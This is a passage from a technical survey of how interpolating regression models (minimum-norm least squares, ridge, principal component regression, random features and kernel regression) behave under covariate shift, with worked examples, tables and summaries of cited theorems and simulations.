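- On the source, ∑_{i≤k} θ_i²/λ_i stays bounded and the minor signal ∑_{i>k} λ_iθ_i² is at most of order 1/n.
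- The shift keeps ‖𝒯‖, tr(𝒰)/tr(𝒱) and n‖Σ_T,min‖/(s + τ) bounded.
- The minor signal weighted by the target, θ_minorᵀΣ_T,minθ_minor, is also at most of order 1/n.

The condition on R_k makes n/R_k at most of order 1/n, and the condition on the total penalty gives the same bound for the factor ((s + τ)/n)² in B_S. In the running example, n‖Σ_T,min‖/s equals √n‖Σ_T,min‖. A single minor direction may therefore have a target variance of up to order 1/√n, n times its source variance, without worsening the rate. But multiplying every minor variance by n would worsen it, because tr(𝒰)/tr(𝒱) would then be n.

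The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which depends on how evenly the target spreads its variance over the major directions. The sample covariance of k coordinates has a relative error of about √(k/n). In the proof, this error times the largest target variance has to be smaller than the average target variance. If all major source variances are 1, n must therefore exceed a multiple of

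k · ( k‖𝒯‖/tr(𝒯) )².

The ratio in brackets is 1 if the target variance is spread evenly, and k if nearly all of it lies along one direction. The required sample size therefore ranges from order k to order k³, or from 10 to 1,000 when k = 10, ignoring constants. The sample must also be large compared with s + τ, or the penalty would remove much of the major signal.

The required sample size is much larger when the major variances are unequal. Even with no shift, the explicit formula contains the factor (λ_1/λ_k)⁸, which is 100 million if the strongest major direction has ten times the variance of the weakest. Tsigler and Bartlett need only a fixed multiple of k samples for a single distribution, so the eighth power probably comes from the proof technique. The theorem therefore recovers the earlier bound but requires a larger sample.

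### Models with fewer parameters than examples

If the minor directions have zero variance under both distributions, the problem reduces to ordinary regression on k coordinates with more examples than coefficients. The variance bound becomes σ² tr(𝒯)/n. The bias is at most of order ‖𝒯‖(τ/n)² ∑ θ_i²/λ_i and vanishes as the penalty goes to zero.

This matches a result that Ge, Tang and colleagues proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023). Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, and for linear regression with Gaussian noise it is least squares. When fitted to source data alone, it has a target error of order tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to logarithmic factors. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information one example from each distribution provides about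 the parameters. In linear regression they are Σ_S/σ² and Σ_T/σ², so the trace is tr(𝒯).

Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Extra minor directions can't reduce the major part of the error because, by their lower bound, even someone who knew which k directions carried the signal would face an error of order σ² tr(𝒯)/n, and an interpolator is fit without that knowledge.

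### Simulated shifts of up to a hundredfold

Tang and colleagues tested the 1/n rate on the source distribution of the running example, with k = 10, Gaussian inputs and noise variance 0.1. The ten major coefficients were each 1/√10 and the minor coefficients were zero. For each sample size they generated random major and minor blocks for the target covariance. In one set of experiments they scaled the blocks so that ‖𝒯‖ was 5, 25 or 100 and tr(𝒰)/tr(𝒱) was 1. In the other they set tr(𝒰)/tr(𝒱) to 5, 25 or 100 and ‖𝒯‖ to 1. They fitted the minimum-norm interpolator and measured its excess risk on 1,000 test inputs, repeating each setting ten times with new data.

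In every setting, plotting excess risk against sample size on logarithmic axes gave a line with a slope near −1. Larger shifts raised the lines without changing their slope. The approximations for the running example predict the same pattern. Without a shift, the major noise, the minor noise and the bias add up to about 2.1/n, and a minor shift factor of 100 raises the total to about 12/n. A shift can therefore make excess risk nearly six times larger at every sample size and still count as harmless when judged only by the rate.

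These runs only weakly test whether the target's spectrum matters, because only the trace can affect the average error when the inputs are Gaussian with equal minor variances. A source with unequal minor variances, or some signal in the minor directions, would have made the test more informative.

### Missing lower bounds and kernels

Showing that a target covariance is harmful requires a lower bound on the error. Tang and colleagues prove that, for one family of source covariances, a large shift into the minor directions slows ridge regression to a rate of 1/√n at best, while principal component regression keeps the rate of 1/n. They leave a general lower bound that matches their upper bounds as an open problem, and no later work seems to have solved it.

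When the source coordinates are independent and symmetric, correlations between coordinates on the target don't affect the average variance, so the lower bound of Mallinar and colleagues extends, on average, to targets with any eigenvectors. The variance for dependent coordinates remains open, as does the bias in general, where the sharp dependence on Σ_T is unknown.

Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, study the related case in which the training and test data change together, and ask which covariance changes keep overfitting benign. They use a standard approximate formula to write the variance as σ²v/(1 − v), and show that changing the covariance in k directions moves v by at most 3k/n, however large the change. The effect of changing the target covariance alone has no such limit, because multiplying the target variance along one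 major direction multiplies the error from that direction by the same factor. The two cases differ because a model trained on the changed data can estimate its coefficients along the stretched directions more accurately.

*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves lower bounds on the best error that any method can guarantee over a class of regression functions. These bounds don't determine the error of a particular interpolator on a particular problem.

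The features in kernel regression often violate the light-tail condition. For example, m cosine waves of a single number x all peak together at x = 0. The rescaled feature vector's component in one direction is therefore about √(2m) with probability of order 1/m, far too often for sub-Gaussian tails when m is large. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) bounds the target error of a kernel method that reweights the examples and projects the problem onto a smaller space. That method relies on a positive ridge penalty, so the bound doesn't show when a kernel model that fits every noisy label stays accurate on a new distribution.

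## Shifts into directions that barely varied in training

An interpolator's coefficients in low-variance directions contain fitted noise and miss some of the signal. These flaws add little error on the source distribution, because its inputs hardly vary in those directions. They add more when the target distribution has more variance there, and the upper bound for arbitrary targets has a separate term for each. A better algorithm can leave out the fitted noise, but it can't recover the signal in directions where the training inputs barely vary.

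### Fitted noise gains weight

In the running example, fitted noise gives each of the n² minor coefficients a variance of about σ²n^(−1.5). If every minor direction has variance λ̃ on the target, the minor part of the target variance is about

n² · λ̃ · σ²n^(−1.5) = σ²λ̃√n.

When λ̃ = 1, the minor directions vary as much as the major ones, and the noise error is σ²√n, which grows with the sample size. The threshold is λ̃ = n^(−1/2), where the error stays at σ² for every n. At that threshold, each minor variance is n times its training value, which is exactly the limit in Mallinar and colleagues' condition β = o(R_k/n), since R_k = n² here.

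The table gives the numbers for k = 10 and σ² = 0.1. In the last row, the target adds variance 1 to just one minor direction.

| Target variance in the minor directions | Total input variance, n = 100 | Minor noise error, n = 100 | Total input variance, n = 10,000 | Minor noise error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1.5), as on the source | 20 | 0.001 | 110 | 0.00001 |
| n^(−1/2) | 1,010 | 0.1 | 1,000,010 | 0.1 |
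| 1 | 10,010 | 1 | 100,000,010 | 10 |
| as on the source, plus 1 in a single direction | 21 | 0.0011 | 111 | 0.0000101 |

(The formula slightly overstates the noise at n = 100, because the ten major coefficients absorb a tenth of it. The third row should be nearer 0.9 than 1.)

Suppose the major coefficients have squared length 1 and the minor ones are zero. A model that always predicts zero then has an excess risk of 1. When λ̃ = 1, the interpolator's target excess risk is about the same as that model's at n = 100 and ten times as high at n = 10,000, even though its source excess risk falls from about 0.02 to 0.0002.

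But these shifts are enormous. Setting λ̃ to 1 multiplies the total input variance by about 500 at n = 100 and by about 900,000 at n = 10,000. Even reaching the dividing line takes a 50-fold and a 9,000-fold increase, respectively. Almost all the variation in such target inputs is in directions that barely varied in training, and measuring the length of the inputs would reveal the change. At n = 100, a tenfold rise in every minor variance takes the total from 20 to 110 but raises the minor noise error only to 0.01, level with the error from the major directions.

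Fitted noise can cause large errors even under a shift that is easy to miss. When the training inputs barely vary in the minor directions, the model needs large coefficients there to fit the noise. The fitted noise has squared length nσ²/s, where s is the sum of the minor variances. The running example is less sensitive to such shifts because its sum is fairly large, s = √n. In the earlier simulation with 60 examples and 1,010 dimensions, the minor variances of 10⁻⁶ added up to only 0.001. Multiplying each of them by 1,000 would raise the total input variance by just 10%, from about 10 to about 11, but the noise error from the minor directions would reach more than 50σ².

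More data from the same source can make matters worse, since each extra noisy label adds about σ²/s to the squared length of the fitted noise. Keep the source as it is at n = 100, with 10,000 minor directions of variance 0.001, and collect 1,000 examples instead. The source variance is about 0.011 in both cases, because the major directions contribute less noise and the minor directions contribute more. On a target with λ̃ = 1, however, the noise error rises from about 1 to about 10. (The two sample sizes in the table involve different sources, since the running example changes with n.)

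*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) describes the same separation in terms of information. Every classifier that interpolates stores the same amount of label noise, so the amount stored can't explain why some predict well. They differ in how much of the noise they express, which Nikolaou measures by how unpredictable the output at a fresh input is when the training sample changes. For minimum-norm least squares, this corresponds to the variance term in the theorem for a single distribution. Because the measure applies to each input separately, a covariate shift can raise the average amount expressed without changing the amount stored.

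One can estimate the measure without labels for the new inputs by training two models on separate halves of the training data and comparing their predictions on those inputs. A large difference would suggest that the models have fitted noise. The comparison would not reveal missed signal, because both models would miss much the same signal and agree on the wrong answer. Nikolaou also finds that the measure fails when some of the candidate models underfit.

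### Signal that training barely revealed

Fitted noise matters little when the extra variance lies in one minor direction chosen before the sample is drawn. In the last row of the table, it adds σ²n^(−1.5) to the error, or 0.0001 at n = 100. A large increase in error can then come only from signal in that direction.

Suppose the true coefficient there is θ_j. With nλ_j = n^(−1/2) and an implicit penalty of √n, the interpolator recovers only about 1/n of it, so at n = 100 it misses 99%. If θ_j = 1, this adds about 0.001 to the error on the source and about 1 to the error on the target, even though the total input variance rises only from 20 to 21. At n = 10,000 the added error falls to one millionth on the source but remains about 1 on the target.

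No method could do much better with these data. Even if all the other coefficients were known exactly, the least-squares estimate of θ_j would have variance σ²/(nλ_j) = σ²√n. With σ² = 0.1, that variance is 1 at n = 100 and 10 at n = 10,000. If the true coefficient has size 1, guessing zero gives a squared error of 1, which is at least as good in both cases.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, prove a general limit of this kind. They consider every possible estimator, including those that know both Σ_S and Σ_T, and bound its worst-case target error from below. If θ can be any vector of length at most 1, their theorem implies that the error under this one-direction shift is at least

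1 / (π² + nλ_j/σ²)

for the least favourable θ. This comes to about 0.09 at n = 100 and 0.10 at n = 10,000. The π² makes the bound looser than the least-squares calculation suggests, but it does establish that the error can't vanish as n grows.

Liu and colleagues allow θ to lie in an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Making the ellipsoid narrow in the minor directions amounts to assuming that they contain little signal, and the narrower it is, the smaller the unavoidable error. This assumption has to come from outside the sample, because the source data contain so little information about those coefficients.

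If the source stays fixed, a direction may be minor at one sample size and learnable at a larger one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the source variance along the ith direction falls as i^(−a) and the target varies equally along the first d directions. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients one example at a time, can estimate only about the first n^(1/(a+1)) coefficients from n examples. The guaranteed target error therefore hardly improves until n reaches about d^(a+1), and then it falls quickly. With a = 2 and d = 20, the threshold is roughly 8,000 examples, ignoring constants. In the running example, more data doesn't help because λ_j shrinks faster than n grows.

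### Why a ridge penalty only partly helps

A ridge penalty shrinks the minor coefficients and the noise in them, but it also shrinks the major coefficients. Tang and colleagues use this tradeoff to prove a lower bound. Their source distribution has k major directions with variance 1 and about √n minor directions with variance of order 1/√n, and their target distribution has variance 1 in every direction.

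The trade-off is easy to work out if we take the constants to be 1 and put all the signal in the major directions. In a minor direction, nλ_i is √n. With a penalty τ well above √n, the noise in each minor coefficient has variance of about σ²√n/τ², and √n of them add up to σ²n/τ². Meanwhile, the penalty removes a fraction of about τ/n from each major coefficient, which costs τ²‖θ‖²/n². A larger τ reduces the noise term and increases the signal term. Since their product doesn't depend on τ, their sum is smallest when they are equal, and it is then

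2σ‖θ‖/√n, at τ = n^(3/4) · √(σ/‖θ‖).

Tang and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound. For large enough n and with high probability, ridge regression with any positive penalty has a target excess risk of at least a constant times min(‖θ‖², σ²)/√n. If the target has no variance in the minor directions, a penalty of √n achieves a rate of 1/n. The same penalty leaves a constant error, about σ²/4 in the simplified calculation, when the target has variance 1 in every direction. On the source distribution, the same trade-off gives a best rate of n^(−3/4).

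This theorem shows the limits of ridge regression when source data give poor estimates of coefficients that matter for target accuracy. It isn't an example of harmful interpolation, because the source varies in only k + √n directions, fewer than the number of examples, so the model can't fit arbitrary noisy labels exactly. With no penalty, ordinary least squares estimates each minor coefficient with a noise variance of σ²/√n, and the target error from all of them is about σ².

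The same conflict does arise in the running example, where the model interpolates when τ = 0. For λ̃ = 1, the noise term is σ²n^1.5/(s + τ)² and the loss of major signal is about (s + τ)²‖θ‖²/n². Their sum can't fall below 2σ‖θ‖n^(−1/4), so even with the best penalty, the error falls more slowly with n than in the instance above. With σ² = 0.1 and ‖θ‖ = 1, the best penalty still reduces the error from 1 under interpolation to about 0.2 at n = 100, and from 10 to about 0.06 at n = 10,000.

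### Principal component regression

Ridge regression shrinks every direction by an amount that depends on its source variance. Principal component regression instead keeps k directions and discards the rest. In the version that Tang and colleagues analyse, there are 2n examples, and the method works as follows:

1. Compute the sample covariance matrix of the first n inputs, ignoring their labels, and take its k leading eigenvectors as the columns of a p × k matrix Û.
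2. Replace each of the other n inputs x with its k coordinates Ûᵀx.
3. Run ordinary least squares on these coordinates and their labels, which gives a vector b of k coefficients.
4. Use Ûb as the coefficient vector for the original inputs.

The final vector is zero in every direction perpendicular to the columns of Û, so label noise can add error in only a few directions. If Û captured the major directions exactly and all the signal lay in them, the target error would be about σ²tr(𝒯)/n, however much the target varied in the minor directions. As before, tr(𝒯) is the sum of the ratios of target to source variance over the major directions.

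In practice the estimated directions are slightly tilted. Let Δ be the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and the true major subspace. Up to constants, and provided that Δ is small and n is large enough, Tang and colleagues bound the target error by

σ² tr(𝒯)/n + ‖θ‖² (λ_1/λ_k)² ‖Σ_T‖ Δ².

The second term is there because a tilted direction turns some of the major signal into minor coefficients, which the target may weight heavily. The tilt itself is at most of order

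λ_1/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}) · √(r_0/n),

where r_0 is the total source variance divided by λ_1. In the lower-bound instance, the √n minor variances add up to a constant, so r_0 stays bounded and Δ² is of order 1/n. The target error is therefore of order 1/n as well, whereas ridge regression can't beat 1/√n.

The advantage is smaller in the running example, where r_0 is k + √n. Each estimated direction is tilted by a minor component of squared length about s/n = 1/√n, which determines the rate when λ̃ = 1. With ‖θ‖ = 1 and n examples for each half of the procedure, this tilt adds about 0.1 to the error at n = 100 and 0.01 at n = 10,000, and label noise adds another 0.01 and 0.0001. The method still beats the best ridge penalty, but by less than a comparison of 1/n with 1/√n would suggest. Interpolation needs many minor directions to be harmless on the source, whereas principal component regression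 does not need them and works best when their total variance is small.

A clear gap between the major and minor variances is essential, as the denominator λ_k − λ_{k+1} shows. Without one, small sampling errors can swap a major direction for a minor one. The gap also helps with choosing k, which the theory assumes is known. In the running example with n = 100 and k = 10, the ten largest eigenvalues of the sample covariance lie between about 0.5 and 2 and the others lie near 0.1, so the right k is easy to see. If the variances fall off smoothly, as in a power law, there is no such gap.

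Choosing k too large by even one can substantially increase the target error. In the running example, the extra direction has source variance n^(−1.5), so its least-squares coefficient has noise variance σ²√n. This equals the interpolator's total noise variance across all n² minor directions, and it adds the same error on a target with λ̃ = 1. In the lower-bound instance, one extra direction adds σ²/√n to the error, which is too much to keep the 1/n rate. Choosing k too small leaves out signal from a major direction, and more data does not recover it.

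Principal component regression also depends on the signal being confined to the major directions. The fuller bound of Tang and colleagues includes the term θ_minorᵀΣ_T,minθ_minor, which is all the signal in the minor directions, weighted by the target covariance. If θ_j = 1 in a minor direction j and the target adds variance 1 along it, principal component regression has an error of about 1, the same as the interpolator.

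Stochastic gradient descent can have a similar effect without computing any eigenvectors. Liu and colleagues analyse a single pass over the data with shrinking step sizes. They find that this procedure estimates the coefficients along strong source directions and leaves those along weak ones close to zero. The initial step size largely determines which directions count as strong.

### A simulated comparison

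Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on a version of the lower-bound instance with ⌊√n⌋ minor directions, each with variance n^(−1/2). The target variance was 1 in every direction. As in their first simulation, the inputs were Gaussian, the noise variance was 0.1 and the signal lay in ten major directions. They tried ridge penalties of 10⁻⁸, √n, n^(3/4) and n.

On logarithmic axes, the excess risk of principal component regression fell with a slope of −0.99 as n grew, very close to the theoretical −1. With the best ridge penalty, n^(3/4), the slope was −0.48, very close to the theoretical −1/2. Some other penalties left an error that did not go away with more data. Under the approximations above, this error for large n is about 0.1 with almost no penalty, 0.025 with a penalty of √n, and 0.25 with a penalty of n, which halves the major coefficients.

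The simulation confirms the rates, but its setup is close to ideal for principal component regression, with a wide gap and no signal in the minor directions. The training data contain usable information about the minor coefficients, and unpenalized least squares can estimate all of them with a total error of about σ² = 0.1. Principal component regression discards that information, so it would do worse than least squares on this target if more than about a tenth of the signal's squared length lay in the minor directions.

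## The exact target error of random features regression

The bounds so far don't show whether a shift raises or lowers the error when the major and minor terms are of similar size. Answering that requires an exact formula. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) derived one for a simple neural network with a random first layer in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*.

### A network with a random first layer

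The random features model is a two-layer network with N hidden units. Its first layer is an N × p matrix of independent standard normal weights that stay fixed during training. For each row w of this matrix, an input x produces the feature h(wᵀx/√p)/√N, where h is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, h(u) = max(0, u). Ridge regression with penalty τ then fits the second layer, which has one coefficient per feature. If N is larger than n and τ is zero, the network interpolates the training labels.

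The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the labels follow the same linear model as before. Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the p entries of θ independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/p. The signal is therefore isotropic (no direction is favoured), and the squared length of θ is about 1. The numbers n, p and N go to infinity with p/n and N/n fixed (the proportional limit).

Assuming linear labels loses little generality in this limit, even though the network is nonlinear. A linear function of the inputs has p coefficients, while a quadratic one has about p²/2 more. If n is proportional to p, the examples reveal something useful about the linear coefficients but almost nothing about the quadratic ones. For a wide class of nonlinear relations, the part that no linear function can capture acts as extra label noise.

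The features simplify in the same way. Apart from a constant, h(wᵀx/√p) is the sum of a linear part √ρ · wᵀx/√p and a nonlinear remainder. Let m_S = tr(Σ_S)/p be the average source variance and z a normal variable with that variance. Then

√ρ = E[z h(z)]/m_S,

and the remainder has variance Var h(z) − ρm_S. The remainders of different training examples are nearly uncorrelated. In a very wide network, the Gram matrix of the features is therefore close to ρXXᵀ/p plus a multiple of the identity. Dividing by ρ gives

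XXᵀ/p + ωI, where ω = Var h(z)/ρ − m_S.

The nonlinearity thus has the same effect as a ridge penalty of pω in linear regression on the raw inputs. Like the minor directions in the linear model, the remainders absorb label noise and shrink the rest of the fit. For the ReLU with m_S = 1, ρ is 1/4 and ω is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36.

This is also why the overfitting isn't benign. Benign overfitting requires an implicit penalty that is small compared with n, but pω grows in proportion to n. The network therefore misses a fixed share of every coefficient, and its finite width adds further error because the remainders can spread the fitted noise over only about N directions. These errors may be small, but they persist however large n becomes. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) instead studies random features in the benign regime, where the source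 error is near-optimal, and proves that the target excess risk still doesn't converge to zero when the input shift is large.

### Least squares as a warm-up

With fewer dimensions than examples, ordinary least squares has no bias, and the earlier bound puts its target error at order σ² tr(Σ_TΣ_S⁻¹)/n. For Gaussian inputs, the exact average is

σ² tr(Σ_TΣ_S⁻¹)/(n − p − 1) = σ²/(n − p − 1) · ∑ λ̃_i/λ_i.

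Tripuraneni and colleagues call λ̃_i, the target variance along the i-th source eigenvector, an overlap coefficient. If the target has different eigenvectors, λ̃_i is a weighted average of the target's eigenvalues, where each eigenvalue's weight is the squared cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and the i-th source eigenvector.

The target error of random features regression also depends on Σ_T only through the overlap coefficients. With an isotropic signal, the products of errors in different source directions average out, and only the pairs (λ_i, λ̃_i) matter. In the limit, the error depends on their joint spectral distribution, which gives the share of directions with each pair of values. A bounded change to the variance in one direction doesn't affect this distribution, so the theory can't describe the one-direction shifts that cause large errors when a single minor direction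 carries a lot of signal.

The effect of a shift is easy to compute in a family with only two source variances. For some c > 1, a share 1/(c + 1) of the directions have source variance λ_i = c and the rest have λ_i = 1/c, so the average is 1. The target variances are proportional to λ_i^t and rescaled to average 1. There is no shift at t = 1. Increasing t moves variance towards the high-variance directions, and decreasing it moves variance towards the low-variance ones.

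For example, if c = 4 and p = 100, there are 20 strong directions with variance 4 and 80 weak ones with variance 0.25. For n = 200 and σ² = 0.1, the least-squares error is 0.10 without a shift, 0.33 at t = 0 (where the target has variance 1 in every direction), and 0.03 at t = 2.

### From variances to error

Tripuraneni and colleagues state their theorem in terms of integrals over the joint spectral distribution. The formulas become more readable when written in terms of q_i, the share of the i-th coefficient that the network misses on average. For an interpolating network (N > n and τ = 0) whose source and target inputs have the same average variance, the calculation goes as follows:

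1. Compute ω from the function h and the average source variance.
2. Find the positive number x that solves x = 1/(ω + A_S), where A_S is the average of λ_iq_i over all p directions and q_i = 1/(1 + xλ_in/p). There is exactly one solution, and plugging trial values into the right-hand side repeatedly leads to it.
3. Compute A_T, the average of λ̃_iq_i, and B_T, the average of λ̃_iq_i². Compute B_S in the same way as B_T, with λ_i in place of λ̃_i.
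4. The bias is B_T, and the variance is

(A_T − B_T) · (σ² + B_S)/(ω + B_S) + n/(N − n) · (σ² + A_S)(ω + A_T)/(ω + A_S).

The variance includes the randomness of the training inputs and the first layer as well as label noise.

The missed share has the form s/(s + nλ_i) familiar from the linear model, with p/x as the implicit penalty s. Rearranging the equation for x gives

p/x = pω + ∑ λ_iq_i.

The implicit penalty is therefore the penalty due to the nonlinearity plus the sum of the source variances of all directions, each weighted by how much of its coefficient the network misses. In the linear model, s was the sum of the minor variances, which amounts to setting q_i to 1 for minor directions and 0 for major ones, but the exact equation doesn't require dividing the directions this way.

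The second term of the variance comes from the finite width. It grows without limit as N falls towards n and disappears as N goes to infinity. In this infinite-width limit, the error equals that of linear ridge regression with penalty pω, and adding an explicit penalty τ changes ω to ω + τ/ρ throughout. With a finite width and a positive penalty, the equation for x and the formula for the variance are longer, but the procedure is the same. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared the predictions with simulated networks at p = 512 and found excellent agreement.

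In the example with 20 strong and 80 weak directions, a ReLU network of infinite width has x ≈ 1.95. It misses about 6% of each strong coefficient and 51% of each weak one. The table gives its error and the least-squares error on the three targets. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 on each target.

| | Target variance, strong / weak | Least squares | Network, bias | Network, variance | Network, total |
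|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 4.92 / 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.03 |
| t = 1, no shift | 4 / 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.09 |
| t = 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.33 | 0.206 | 0.078 | 0.28 |

The network's total error is close to that of least squares, even though only the network fits every noisy label exactly. As n/p grows, q_i approaches pω/(nλ_i), and the infinite-width error approaches σ² tr(Σ_TΣ_S⁻¹)/n. With plenty of data per input dimension, a very wide interpolator therefore loses the same amount of accuracy to a covariate shift as least squares does. At the ratio in the table, however, most of the network's error on the hardest target comes from signal it fails to learn, while all the least-squares error comes from label noise.

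### Easier and harder shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues use the overlap coefficients to rank targets without reference to a particular network. One target is easier than another if two conditions hold:

- Its average variance is no larger.
- The ratio of its variance to the other target's variance never falls as the source variance λ increases.

The easier of two targets has relatively more of its variance in directions that the source data cover well. A shift is easy if the target is easier than the source, and hard if the target is harder. This ordering is partial, because many pairs of targets don't meet the second condition in either direction. Within the two-variance family, a larger exponent t always gives an easier target.

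A harder shift always raises the least-squares error, because that error weights each target variance by 1/λ_i, which is largest where the harder target has relatively more variance. The same argument applies to the bias of random features regression when the average variances are equal, because the weight q_i² also falls as λ_i rises.

For the total error, Tripuraneni and colleagues also require σ² ≤ ω. With a ReLU, this limits the noise variance to about 36% of the signal variance. The condition is stricter than necessary for an interpolating network, because the total weight on each target variance in the formula above falls with λ_i as long as σ² ≤ 2ω + B_S. A harder shift therefore can't lower the error at any noise level up to that bound.

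### Where the ordering fails

Very noisy labels can reverse the ranking. With the same variances and p = 100 but only 25 training examples, the infinitely wide ReLU network misses 48% of each strong coefficient and 94% of each weak one. When σ² = 0.1, the errors are in the expected order, with 0.40 at t = 2, 0.50 without a shift and 0.81 at t = 0. When σ² = 4, they are 1.73, 1.63 and 1.33, so the hardest target, t = 0, has the lowest error.

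The reversal happens because the weight on fitted noise is proportional to q_i(1 − q_i), which peaks when the network learns half of a coefficient, as it does at the border between major and minor directions in the linear model. With 25 examples, the strong directions are almost exactly at this peak, while the weak ones are so poorly covered that they absorb little noise. An easier target puts more variance in the strong directions, where more of the noise is. In this example the order changes at σ² ≈ 2.1, where the error is already about 1.08, slightly worse than always predicting zero. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with 16 times as many hidden units as examples, and it disappeared when they tuned the ridge penalty.

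Shifts that the partial order can't compare are a more common problem. For example, four equally large groups of directions might have source variances 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. In the same order, the variances might be 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24 for target A, and 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6 for target B. With a lot of data, the weights on the target variances become nearly proportional to 1/λ_i, so target B has the higher error because most of its variance is in the weakest group. With little data, the network learns almost nothing outside the strongest group, so target A has the higher error because it has less variance there. Tripuraneni and colleagues showed that the width of the network and the choice of h can also determine which target has the higher error.

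For incomparable shifts, there are upper and lower bounds on the error relative to the source. These bounds are tight when the ratio λ̃_i/λ_i only slightly breaks the required order, but they can be very loose. For target B, for example, they allow a bias between 0.86 and 15 times the source bias.

The average input variance causes trouble of a different kind if it changes between source and target. The linear part of each feature has slope √ρ, which generally depends on the size of the inputs. Let ξ be the slope on the target divided by the slope on the source. On target inputs the network's average prediction multiplies the i-th true coefficient by ξ(1 − q_i), so the bias becomes the average of

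λ̃_i(1 − ξ(1 − q_i))².

If ξ is greater than 1, the network overestimates the coefficients that it has learned well, and further learning can increase the bias.

A ReLU avoids this because its output grows in proportion to its input, which keeps ξ at 1. But for h(u) = u·exp(−u²), which flattens and then falls as u grows, ρ is 1/(1 + 2m)³ for inputs with average variance m. If the average variance is 1 on the source and 0.25 on the target, ξ ≈ 2.8. A perfectly learned coefficient is then 2.8 times too large on the target, and its squared error is 3.3 times that of predicting zero. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that easier shifts could raise both the bias and the total error in this setting, even with the best ridge penalty. Rescaling source and target inputs to the same average variance, a common preprocessing step, removes the problem.

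### Kernels and unevenly spread signals

The infinite-width network is a special case of kernel regression, for which Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula covering any kernel, any true function and any pair of input distributions. Let λ_i now be the source variances of the kernel's features and Σ_T the features' second-moment matrix on the target. With a ridge penalty τ, the implicit penalty κ solves

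κ = τ + ∑ λ_iq_i, where q_i = κ/(κ + nλ_i).

If u has entries q_iθ_i, the missed part of each coefficient, their formula rearranges to

target excess risk = uᵀΣ_Tu + γ_T · (σ² + source excess risk), where γ_T = (1/n) ∑ (λ̃_i/λ_i)(1 − q_i)².

Replacing Σ_T with Σ_S gives an equation for the source excess risk. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The exact formula multiplies γ_T by the sum of σ² and the source excess risk, because signal the model fails to capture disturbs the other coefficients much as label noise does. The approximation for fitted noise in the linear model multiplies γ_T by σ² alone.

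Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines. They drew training images uniformly and adjusted each image's probability in the target distribution to make the predicted error as low or as high as possible. Kernel regression and three-layer ReLU networks with 2,000 units per layer had errors close to the predictions. Their target error was below the source error when the predicted error was minimized and above it when the predicted error was maximized. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't fully rigorous, and treats the model's output as Gaussian.

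This formula allows any θ, so we can use it to check how much the ranking of shifts depends on the signal being isotropic. We use the earlier example with 200 training examples, but with all the signal in the 20 strong directions and signal variance 1 on the source. Without label noise, the infinite-width error is 0.0050 at t = 2, 0.0045 without a shift and 0.0027 at t = 0. The t = 0 target, which is the hardest under an isotropic signal, is now the easiest because it has the least variance in the only directions that carry signal. Label noise of variance 0.1 restores the usual order, with errors of 0.019 at t = 2, 0.027 without a shift and 0.053 at t = 0.

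Benign overfitting requires signal of roughly this kind, concentrated in the major directions. The partial order is therefore more reliable for predicting errors from fitted noise than errors from missed signal.

Later papers use other methods to derive formulas for fixed, unevenly spread coefficients. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* uses random matrix theory for linear ridge regression with Gaussian inputs. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) adds a random first layer without a nonlinearity and gives the target error throughout training by stochastic gradient descent.

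The assumption of Gaussian inputs is harder to drop when the features are nonlinear. For linear ridge regression, *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* obtains the exact target error for much more general inputs and labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift* that common kernels still reduce to a linear part plus a ridge penalty for many non-Gaussian inputs, if tr(Σ_TΣ_S⁻¹)/p grows more slowly than √p. However, they derive only upper bounds on the target error.

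For the case without covariate shift, *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) replaces the Gaussian assumption with the condition that quadratic functions of the features stay close to their averages. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) shows that an equivalent Gaussian model still predicts the error of ridge regression when n and N are not proportional to p. However, *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that the usual Gaussian replacement gives the wrong answer for some random features problems with quadratic scaling, and proposes a corrected one.

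As of October 2026, Laguerre knew of only two papers on random features regression under covariate shift, the one by Tripuraneni and colleagues and the 2024 paper on the benign regime (*Is sophistication a panacea?*, 2026). No one seems to have derived the exact target error for nonlinear random features with non-Gaussian inputs yet.

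## Whether more parameters make an interpolator more robust

Large neural networks tend to lose less accuracy than small ones when the input distribution changes. Classical learning theory doesn't predict this. A well-known bound on the target error, by Ben-David and colleagues, rises with model capacity, but an upper bound can rise without the error itself rising. The formulas for minimum-norm interpolation and random features give a more definite answer about whether size helps, but the answer depends on what grows when a model gets bigger.

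### Three meanings of overparameterization

"Overparameterization" can refer to any of three ratios:

- the input dimension relative to the number of examples, p/n
- the effective rank of the minor directions relative to the number of examples, R_k/n
- the width of a network relative to the number of examples, N/n, with the inputs unchanged

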